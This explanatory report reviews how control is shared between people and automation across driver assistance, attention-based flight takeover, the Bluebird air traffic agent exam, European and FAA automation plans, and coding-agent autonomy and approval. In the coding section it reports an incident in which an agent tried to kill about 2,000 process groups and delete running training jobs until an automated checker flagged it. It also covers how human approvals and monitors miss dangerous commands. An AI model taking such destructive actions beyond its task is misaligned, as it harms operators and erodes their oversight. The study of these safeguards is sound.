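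Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose running each strategy against the full simulation and using any failures to improve the driver model, but they had not yet done this, and no people took part in the study. They also note that the usual synthesis methods unrealistically assume that a controller can observe the driver's mental state.

In normal mode, the car is supposed to apply the driver's chosen acceleration. But in two of the three steps that remain in that mode in the published simulation extract, the car speeds up although the driver chose to brake or hold a steady speed. The extract may combine values from different moments, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

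### Comparing where pilot and machine are looking

Air-Guardian tries to avoid predicting the pilot's behaviour by measuring attention during the flight. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained a neural network to fly by imitating experts. An algorithm calculates which parts of the image most influence the network's output, and an eye tracker records where the pilot is looking. The system finds the centre of each attention pattern. If the centres are further apart than a set threshold, the network takes over. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, which would make the network take over when the two agree.)

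Six people took part in each of two tests. In a simulator, they flew 60 rounds through a canyon alone and 60 with the guardian. With a real quadrotor, they flew towards a red chair 48 times alone and 48 with the guardian.

| Test | Measure | Pilot alone | With guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Collision rate | 46% | 23% |
| Quadrotor | Average maximum distance from the direct route | 1.03 | 0.86 |
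| Quadrotor | Average maximum speed | 1.56 | 1.10 |

The collision rate halved for participants who had no training in the task. The researchers chose untrained people because the network did not fly better than professional pilots. The simulator result therefore shows that a fairly skilled network can help novices, but it may not carry over to professionals.

The main quadrotor results are weaker evidence about attention because they appear to use the attention pattern of a second network, trained to imitate one pilot, in place of the participants' own gaze. If so, the guardian responded to that network's attention pattern no matter who was flying. The researchers also flew the quadrotor with an eye tracker, but report those flights only in supplementary material.

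A pilot and a network can attend to different things without either being wrong, whereas if a drone's map and camera show different places, at least one of them must be misleading. The pilot might be watching another aircraft that the network never learned to recognise, or checking an instrument before looking back at the obstacle. Using a single centre of attention can also create a false difference. If the network attends equally to a rock on the left and a rock on the right, its centre of attention is the empty space between them, and a pilot looking at either rock will seem to be looking in the wrong place.

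Matching attention doesn't prove that the flight is safe either. A pilot can look straight at a rock and still steer into it, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't fully guarantee safety if it doesn't check the pilot's commands while attention matches. In their appendix, they argue mathematically that similar attention leads to similarly good control, where attention means the rate at which a steering command changes when the image changes. Eye movements don't measure that rate, and even if they did, two pilots could respond identically to every change in the image while one always steered ten degrees further left.

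The experiments also do not show whether comparing attention caused the improvement. Any rule that often handed control from a novice to a better-trained network might reduce collisions. Researchers could test this by having the guardian take over at random moments for the same total time. If collisions fell just as much, the benefit would come from the network's flying, and the eye tracker would be unnecessary.

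## Testing AI agents as air traffic controllers

An agent that takes traffic from an air traffic controller has to match a professional, whereas the network in Air-Guardian only had to fly better than untrained people. Air traffic control already has regulated exams for deciding whether a person is good enough. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted one of these exams for software and tested two agents with it. Neither passed, although the assessors wrote in their published comments that both kept aircraft the required distance apart.

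The study is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services. Half a century of research has automated few of controllers' decisions. Carvell and colleagues argue that this is partly because researchers simplify the job to suit their methods, so an agent can do very well on a problem that no controller faces.

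### A trainee course rebuilt for software

NATS puts all its new trainees through a five-month course called Area Basic. They study in the classroom and direct traffic in about 30 simulator exercises set in Medway, a fictional en-route sector, while someone else plays the pilots. Instructors grade six competencies: safety, controlling (choosing instructions that get aircraft where they need to go), planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication, and human factors such as how trainees cope with their own mistakes.

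The Bluebird team rebuilt the exercises in a digital twin, a simulator that reproduces UK airspace and its traffic. Developers can run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they like, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do from human trainees.

The exercises contain carefully placed conflicts, and if a simulated aircraft climbed slightly too fast, it could remove one. To check for this, the researchers took the instructions that trainees had given in 46 runs on the college's simulator and replayed them in the digital twin. On average, aircraft ended up within 0.26 nautical miles and 37 feet of their original paths. In the worst of the three exam exercises, about 8% of aircraft strayed beyond the limits of 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the team checked by hand that these deviations had not created or removed a conflict.

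### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

Both agents receive the same information and can give the same instructions. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. Its decision tree starts with the main rules, which keep aircraft apart. If two aircraft need to swap altitudes, for example, Hawk can turn them away from each other before one climbs and the other descends. It then applies a second set of rules, meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising altitude.

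Falcon plans the whole path of every aircraft as a series of points with an altitude at each. It improves the plan with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES:

1. The algorithm generates many random variations on the current plan.
2. It scores each one for safety, for efficiency and for whether aircraft leave the sector as agreed.
3. It shifts its next round of variations towards the plans that scored best, and repeats.

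Neither agent uses a neural network to choose its clearances, and the versions tested date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how well newer learning systems could do in the same exam.

### What the exam left out

The study's appendix lists 64 behaviours and marks each as in scope, partly in scope or out of scope. The counts for each competency are as follows.

| Competency | In scope | Partly | Out of scope |
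|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Controlling | 19 | 1 | 6 |
| Planning | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Coordination | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Communication | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Human factors are missing altogether, and Carvell and colleagues leave the question of what they would mean for a machine to later work.

Leaving out spoken communication makes the job easier and changes when aircraft get their instructions. The agents send text commands and can instruct several aircraft at once, while a human controller has to speak to one pilot at a time and listen to each reply. If an exchange takes 8 seconds, the last of six aircraft gets its instruction at least 40 seconds after the first. The team can also switch off the simulated wind if an agent can't deal with it.

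Of the exam's gaps, the lack of coordination matters most for shared control. When an aircraft moves to another sector, the two controllers agree where and at what altitude the transfer will happen. In the exam, these agreements were already in place for every aircraft. The agents had to keep them, but didn't have to propose one, answer a neighbour's request or ask the next sector for help in solving a conflict.

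If an agent ran a real sector, those exchanges would be its main contact with people. A neighbouring controller dealing with a thunderstorm might ask it to hold back three aircraft, and it would need to work out whether it could and reply in time. One concept from the workshop on DEMA, the Swedish assistant for en-route controllers, was entirely about such negotiation. A high grade for coordination in the Bluebird exam shows that an agent can keep to agreements other people have made, which takes much less skill than negotiating them.

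### Two rounds of grades

Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour runs. Instructors watched and wrote a report on every run, grading each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then read the reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. Candidates rarely fail for a small isolated error, but they can fail for a pattern of errors.

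| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. In January, Hawk let three aircraft leave at the wrong altitude. One was so far from its agreed altitude that it affected two sectors above, and Hawk hadn't tried to make it circle while it descended. The assessor also doubted that Hawk's plans considered the overall situation. Hawk's developers then changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed altitude.

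Hawk apparently faced the same three exam exercises both times, and its developers had read detailed reports on the first attempt. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises. But the changes were general, so some of the improvement would probably carry over to other exercises.

To measure how much instructors agreed, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Kendall's W, which is 0 if graders' rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical, was 0.64. This agreement was far better than chance, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about people. But their rankings still differed, and a single assessor gave the final verdict on each agent.

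### Keeping aircraft apart and making sure of it

Safety was the only competency that neither agent achieved. The assessor found no loss of separation in Falcon's runs but several situations in which safety "was not ensured". The report on Hawk listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which Hawk made safe only afterwards by turning the aircraft.

Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and another will cross its path at 32,000 feet in four minutes. At 2,000 feet a minute, the first aircraft will finish its climb with two minutes to spare, so an agent that relies on this prediction could clear it straight to 34,000 feet. But if it climbs at only 700 feet a minute, it will be just 800 feet above the other aircraft when their paths cross, instead of the required 1,000. Trainees learn to stop such a climb at 31,000 feet until the other aircraft has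 passed, or to turn one aircraft first. The aircraft then stay apart even if the pilot is slow, the wind changes or nobody gives another instruction.

This standard matters much more when a person may have to take over than when control stays with an agent that recalculates constantly and never gets distracted. A controller who takes over needs time to understand the traffic, and may not know that an earlier clearance depends on a correction in two minutes. Clearances that stay safe without further instructions give the controller that time. The safety grades are therefore also some evidence that taking over from Hawk or Falcon would have been difficult.

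Hawk's better grade for controlling matters for a similar reason. Carvell and colleagues explain that Hawk's solutions resemble the techniques controllers learn, whereas Falcon tends to look for the most efficient path, even if its behaviour is less orderly and repeatable as a result. A human controller who shares traffic with an agent has to predict what it will do next, and familiar techniques make that easier. The difference might matter less if the agent worked alone.

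### After the exam

Another Bluebird paper, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), is more optimistic about the agents. It says they are already close to human performance in routine scenarios, though certified use with real traffic remains a long-term challenge. Hawk's August grades fit this claim for planning, controlling and coordination, but not for safety. The paper also suggests that agents could, without certification, stand in for controllers in fast simulations of new routes and sector designs, so that only promising ideas go on to expensive trials with people.

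The partners next aim to run a live shadow trial. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe it as potentially the first in the world for a sector of airspace. An agent would receive live flight data and give instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft while controllers handled the real ones, as Karp and Iannotta explained in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Data would flow only one way, so the agent could not affect a real flight. The partners planned the trial for 2026 but do not appear to have published any results.

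A shadow trial would add real weather, real pilots and traffic that no instructor designed. But comparing the agent with the controller would get harder as the trial went on. Once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, the live data no longer match the agent's decisions, and the simulator has to predict what would have happened to that aircraft. The controllers also never have to respond to the agent, so a successful trial would be further evidence of the agent's competence but would not test shared control.

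NATS has also built a recruitment platform on the simulator, BLADE, to assess applicants for controller training.

### What a pass would justify

Even an agent with satisfactory grades in everything would only match a trainee who has finished a five-month introductory course. Trainees who pass still need more training before they get a licence.

The exam also depends on what instructors know about people. Someone who handles three difficult exercises well has probably understood the principles and will cope with a fourth. That inference is less certain for software, which may handle one arrangement of traffic perfectly and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that lost separation twice an hour on average, at random moments, would still have a 5% chance of passing (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

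More exercises would reduce that uncertainty, but they would not settle who should have authority, which is a separate question from competence. At Überlingen, either the controller's order or the TCAS advisories would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. An agent as good as the best controller could cause a similar accident if pilots or neighbouring controllers didn't know whose instruction took priority.

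The exam also doesn't show whether a person would notice the agent failing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. All three require the person to have enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to take it.

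The instructors detected Hawk's errors, which is mildly encouraging, but they were experts whose only task was to find faults. A controller handling their own traffic might easily have missed a clearance that was unsafe for only a minute.

To test this, researchers could stop the agent partway through one of the same exercises, give its traffic to a controller who had been working on another sector, and measure how long the controller took to find every aircraft that needed an instruction. Repeating this with Hawk, Falcon and a human colleague as the previous controller would show whether an agent's style of control makes its traffic harder to take over.

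### A sector, some flights or some tasks

The Bluebird exam gives an agent a whole sector, so it provides the most direct evidence for dividing work by sector. The project also tried this division in an earlier trial, which Karp and Iannotta describe. An agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London, while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no figures.

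| The agent gets | Where it has to fit in with people | What a controller has to take back if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A sector | At the borders | All the traffic in an area they haven't been watching |
| Certain flights | Wherever one of its flights comes near one of theirs | A few flights in an area they already know |
| Certain tasks | On every flight that needs the task | The unfinished tasks |

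Giving the agent its own sector lets controllers work with it much as they already work with neighbouring sectors. The weakness is that a controller who takes over from the agent must first understand the traffic. If a controller needed 10 seconds for each of 15 aircraft, this would take two and a half minutes, and two airliners flying head-on would get 37.5 nautical miles closer in that time. A controller also has to be available to take over, which limits how many staff the arrangement saves.

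Giving the agent certain flights keeps the controller familiar with the area but creates many more possible interactions between the agent's aircraft and the controller's. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs. If the agent takes four of them, 32 pairs consist of one aircraft from each side. Most of these pairs never come close, so choosing the agent's flights well could avoid nearly all the interactions, for example by giving it flights that cross the sector at a steady altitude with no other aircraft nearby. A bad choice would repeat the problem with DEMA-2, whose aircraft was in conflict with three of the controller's.

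Falcon would need considerable changes to share a sector with a human controller. It plans all the aircraft's paths together, but it could then no longer move the ones the controller was handling. It would have to predict what the controller would do with them, and neither the exam nor Falcon's design covers that.

CODA, the adaptive assistant for routine tasks, divides work by task and leaves separation to the controller. This reduces the damage a failure would do, but the controller still has to think about every aircraft, so one controller may not be able to handle many more of them.

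In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues compare teams in which humans and machines have fixed roles with a hybrid in which the roles shift with the traffic. They prefer the hybrid for air traffic control on conceptual grounds, and would leave the final decision to the human. However, shifting roles make it harder to keep track of which aircraft or tasks each side is responsible for.

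### Europe's roadmap to 2045

European plans include all of these divisions in some form. The SESAR Joint Undertaking is the partnership that coordinates the EU's air traffic research. Its *Automation roadmap* sets out four roles for people, numbers them by level of automation, and gives dates for two of the levels.

| Role | What the automation does | What the human does | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
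| Enhanced decision-maker (level 1) | Presents all the feasible options | Makes every decision | – |
| Director (level 2) | Calculates the best solution | Improves it if necessary and has the final say | 2035 |
| Supervisor (level 3) | Manages whatever the human assigns to it | Decides, for example, which aircraft it guides, and can override it | – |
| Safeguarder (level 4) | Runs by itself and suggests a return to a lower level when it nears its limits | Supervises | 2045, for certain phases of flight |

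Europe is to remain at level 0 until 2030, while machine learning is gradually introduced in supporting roles. In the supervisor role, control is divided by flight, and the human chooses which flights the automation handles. That could prevent bad selections, but choosing takes time and requires knowing which kinds of traffic the automation handles poorly. Detailed exam reports like Hawk's could help with this, perhaps more than the grades.

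Level 4 depends on the automation detecting when it has reached its limits. Hawk's six failures to ensure separation are a concern because a system that doesn't detect an unsafe clearance has nothing to trigger a suggestion that a human take back control. Under the roadmap, controllers would also cover wider areas, with qualifications tied to the system they operate instead of to particular sectors, so they might take over difficult traffic in a sector they hardly know.

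### The controllers' federation

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) objects to the principle behind such plans. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024) criticises the "left-over" strategy, in which designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The roadmap comes close to this strategy when it says that people will concentrate on what is too complex to automate. IFATCA points out that the psychologist Paul Fitts warned in 1951, in a study of air traffic control, that people's tasks should be active and not passive.

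IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) proposes that AI tools should work as assistants, for example by improving information about weather and sector load, while controllers and their supervisors keep strategy and final decisions. Its main demands are specific enough to check a design against:

- Controllers stay involved in the core work, so that they keep the skills they need when something unexpected happens.
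- Designers plan for the tool to fail or mislead, with clear modes, fallback procedures and training in working without it.
- A tool that increases workload has to bring a real improvement in safety.
- Designers, manufacturers, regulators and employers share responsibility for errors that come from automation controllers can't see into or influence.

The working group suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in separating aircraft. It sees more potential in prediction and in processing voice and images. IFATCA represents controllers, whose jobs are at stake, so its doubts about replacing them are unsurprising. But it doesn't oppose all AI assistants, and it belongs to the CODA consortium.

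Its argument about skills is hard to reconcile with the roadmap's later stages. A safeguarder who rarely directs traffic will lose practice, and simulator sessions might make up for only part of that loss. The demand that controllers keep every final decision also has a drawback, since each decision takes some of the attention that limits how much traffic one person can handle.

### What is in use in late 2026

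In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that they knew of no operational system that makes a controller's decisions. They considered the closest to be ARGOS, a prototype from Eurocontrol, which runs the upper-airspace control centre in Maastricht. ARGOS relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and was not yet in operation.

AI is reaching real traffic faster in planning than in keeping aircraft apart. The University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026) announces two winter trials over the eastern North Atlantic, in airspace that the UK's NATS controls. The trials will use AI to change flight paths so that aircraft leave fewer contrails, trails of ice cloud that can warm the climate.

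The largest introduction of AI is in the United States. Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build a planning system called SMART, under a 12-year contract worth $875 million. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that SMART analyses airline schedules, weather and the capacity of airports and airspace, then coordinates departure times and routes before aircraft take off. It is meant to find bottlenecks days, weeks or months ahead.

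SMART started in September with the three main airports around Washington, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Deploys AI System to Cut Flight Delays at Washington-Area Airports* (2026). About seven weeks later, the FAA had expanded it nationwide, according to Broderick's *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026). Before the launch, FLYING magazine reported that the first version would cover en-route airspace from 24,000 feet up and that human controllers would remain responsible for separating aircraft.

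This divides the work by time. Software helps arrange the traffic hours or months in advance, and people keep aircraft apart minute by minute. Controllers never have to take back control of an aircraft from SMART, but they have to deal with its mistakes. If it underestimates a storm, they get a sector with too many aircraft and have to slow or reroute traffic already in the air.

Sceptics quoted in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) wonder whether technology that helps airline dispatchers can scale up to the whole country. Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that others say it leaves larger problems unsolved. One of these problems is staffing. TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive* reports that the US has around 11,000 controllers, about 1,560 below the FAA's target. SMART could ease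 that shortage if it spreads traffic more evenly, or add to the strain if airlines use the capacity it finds to schedule more flights. Delay figures won't show which is happening, so the FAA would also need to measure how many aircraft each controller handles at the busiest times.

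## Dividing work between developers and software agents

Many software developers already let agents act on real systems, whereas few air traffic agents control real aircraft yet. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a small survey from April 2026 in which 59% of developers used AI agents. The developer assigns a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works through it in steps, sometimes asking permission before the next one.

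### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Makes the plans; calls on the agent or approves its suggestions before it acts |
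| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and does most of the work | Gives advice and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approves or rejects those actions; can set in advance which ones need approval |
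| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Can read the activity log and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, writing the same research report at all five levels. At level 3 it might ask the user what the report needs to do, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation.

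Their proposed test of autonomy undermines that separation. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually increases user involvement until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. A weak agent designed to work alone would therefore get a low autonomy rating because it needed help.

Coding agents also let users combine the roles. A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be part observer and part collaborator by turning off approval requests, watching the agent work, then interrupting it and rewriting a file by hand. When Wu and colleagues piloted a survey with the five roles as answers, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

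### Authority in four parts

In September 2026, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, proposed a way to describe such changes within one project. A metamodel is a set of building blocks for making models. Theirs has seven:

- *actors*, who may be people or agents
- *tasks*
- the *capabilities* that tasks require
- *artifacts*, such as code and test results
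- *collaboration patterns*, which set out who works with whom and how they decide
- *constraints*, such as a rule that a person must approve every release
- the *context*, such as a regulated industry

Like the team design patterns for naval vessels, a collaboration pattern is reusable. An actor has no permanent level of autonomy. For a given actor, the level depends on the situation:

autonomy level = f(task, context, collaboration pattern)

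The same agent might repair a prototype by itself but only suggest changes to a hospital's software. Hasan and colleagues define autonomy as authority over executing a task, dividing it into smaller ones, starting new tasks, and changing the collaboration, for example by bringing in another agent.

| Level | Execute | Divide | Start | Change the collaboration | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
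| AL0: passive tool | No | No | No | No | Always |
| AL1: suggestive assistant | Suggests only | No | No | No | Required |
| AL2: delegated executor | Yes | No | No | No | Depend on context |
| AL3: proactive actor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Required if critical |
| AL4: autonomous orchestrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Oversight |

### One bug fix, from report to release

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice if they double-click the "Pay" button. The following table applies the metamodel to an ordinary repair of this bug. The developer keeps authority over the collaboration throughout.

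| Step | What happens | Agent's level | Change of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | A customer complains. The developer opens a task and asks the agent for possible causes | AL1 | None |
| 2. Reproduction | The developer picks a cause and tells the agent to write a test that triggers the double charge | AL2 | The agent gains execution |
| 3. Repair | The developer approves a plan. The agent divides it into changes to the payment page and the server, then starts an extra check of the refund code | AL3 | The agent gains dividing and starting |
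| 4. Review | The developer brings in a colleague who knows the payment system. The agent makes the corrections they ask for | AL2 | Dividing and starting return to the developer |
| 5. Release | A constraint requires human approval. The developer gives it, and the agent puts the new version online | AL2 | The agent can't execute the release until the developer approves |
| 6. Monitoring | The agent watches the payments and restores the old version if errors pass a set limit | None fits | The agent gains starting, for this one task |

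In the last step, monitoring, the agent may start and execute a task but not divide it, which puts it between AL2 and AL3. An actor can have or lack each of the four authorities, which gives 16 combinations. The five levels cover only four of these combinations, because an actor has no authority at either AL0 or AL1. Levels of automation had the same problem with cockpit automation. Listing the four authorities separately would describe the monitoring step exactly.

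Another gap is that the four authorities don't include the right to approve somebody else's work, which is the most important right in the release step. The metamodel has to express it as a constraint or as part of the collaboration pattern. The formula for the autonomy level doesn't include constraints, but Hasan and colleagues plan to work out how constraints should affect the level.

Hasan and colleagues evaluated the metamodel in a walk-through on paper, using it to describe an existing requirements tool that some of them had helped to build. In the tool, agents playing a product owner, a developer and a quality specialist help a user to write and rank requirements. While the product-owner agent writes the requirements, the developer and quality agents only make suggestions (AL1). Afterwards, those two agents produce their own rankings (AL2). The metamodel can therefore represent a change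 of level between two planned activities. No agent in the walk-through reached AL3 or AL4, no unexpected event changed anyone's authority, and no development team used the metamodel to organise its work.

### What the agent can reach, and what it can undo

The risk of an action depends only partly on whether a person approves it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, May 2026) separates *autonomy*, how far the agent can go without a person's involvement or approval, from *agency*, what it can see and affect. Feng and colleagues had already drawn this distinction, and Safin and Balta added five levels of agency. The examples here apply these levels to the shop.

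| Agency | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the material it receives | Suggest a cause from a pasted error message |
| 2 | Safe local tools | Run a test in a sealed-off environment |
| 3 | Outside sources, but only to read | Look up the payment company's documentation |
| 4 | Outside changes that are easy to undo | Submit a draft repair for review |
| 5 | Outside changes that are costly to undo | Send refunds to customers |

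A developer's approval does not make an action easier to undo, so a mistaken refund is just as hard to recover with approval as without it. Safin and Balta argue that an agent's independence and its power to do lasting damage should limit each other, because an agent that works with less supervision has fewer people to catch its errors.

Designers can adjust an agent's autonomy or its agency. They can reduce autonomy by adding a checkpoint where the agent always stops, or by telling it to consult a person when it is unsure. They can reduce agency by removing a tool, restricting what the tool accepts, or making the agent write a draft that takes effect only when someone confirms it.

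One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether an action is reversible. A public office uses agents to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. Safin and Balta put the emails at agency level 4, partly because the recipients can correct mistakes. A colleague can forward a misdirected document, but will still have read the personal data in it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

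### How developers supervise in practice

In a February 2026 report based on millions of interactions with its models, Anthropic found that people changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. This is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. Users were supplying technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction regardless of the user's experience.

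A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that in about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Language models classified the decisions and the users' expertise from transcripts, so the percentages are approximate.

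Anthropic's February report found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. But in its Claude Code sessions, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference.

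Interruption rates leave out the objections users make after an agent has finished its turn. In the same data, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and they were about ten times as likely to object in this way as to interrupt. An air traffic controller who waited until an agent had finished would often be too late to correct it.

Many developers seem to want coding agents to ask for approval sometimes, but not constantly. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on adjusting coding agents' autonomy, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. However, *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) compared five widely used coding agents and found no public documentation that any of them applies a meaningful penalty for interrupting the user. Friday, the office assistant from 2000,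 included such a penalty in its model.

### Too many steps to approve

Most turns are still short. The median was about 45 seconds in Anthropic's February data and 20 seconds in *SWE-chat*, although the longest 0.1% lasted about 45 minutes or more in both. Agents can handle much longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that public models can now complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time.

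Suppose such a task takes an agent 500 actions and the developer needs 10 seconds to approve each one. The approvals take 83 minutes in total, which might be worthwhile for several days' work. But the developer has to be available throughout. If they take two minutes on average to notice each request, the agent spends almost 17 hours waiting.

The approvals may also do little to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention directly, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers blocked it, with the rate falling from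 about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. In the 500-action example, 450 requests would come after the first 50.

An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it let through, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. In August, Anthropic made this checker the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

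Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they would have had to deal with a deleted database themselves. The announcement also omits how often the checker blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the testers did so badly that greater care on real projects would have to make a very large difference for them to match the checker.

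Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, published in November, suggests that careless approval of agents' actions persists in real projects. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure for the others was 67%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Reviewing code is different from approving actions because a command can expose a password without changing the code that the developer later reads.

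Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey therefore provides no evidence that warning people about the risks makes them check more carefully. However, it relied on self-reports, and a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar command.

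### What a repository can take back

A code repository stores a project's files and their earlier versions. An agent can work on a separate copy, called a branch, and a person can compare its changes with the original before accepting them. Unlike air traffic, which keeps moving, the files stay as they are if the agent stops to ask a question.

Developers often reject code that agents write. In *SWE-chat*, users saved 59% of agent-written code and chose not to keep most of the rest. Anthropic points out that software suits this kind of supervision unusually well because people can test, compare and review it before release.

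Version control can only undo changes to files in the repository. Restoring an old version of the shop's code doesn't refund the customers it charged twice, and anyone who saw a leaked password still knows it after it is deleted from the file. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The automated checker flagged the commands before they ran.

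Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's February data appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the 500-action task would include four. The developer could handle four requests far more easily than 500, and would be more likely to read them. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognise. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy won't ask before deleting it, so restricting the agent's access is safer than relying on it to notice.

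In Wu and colleagues' survey, though, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Requiring approval for four dangerous actions wouldn't prevent a harmless but useless repair, so the developer also needs to check the plan at the start and the result at the end.

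Pausing an agent can also cause problems. While it waits, colleagues keep changing the repository, so its repair may no longer fit the code, and the shop keeps charging people twice until somebody releases a fix. If a recent update introduced the fault, the developer can restore the previous version first, then give the agent as long as it needs.
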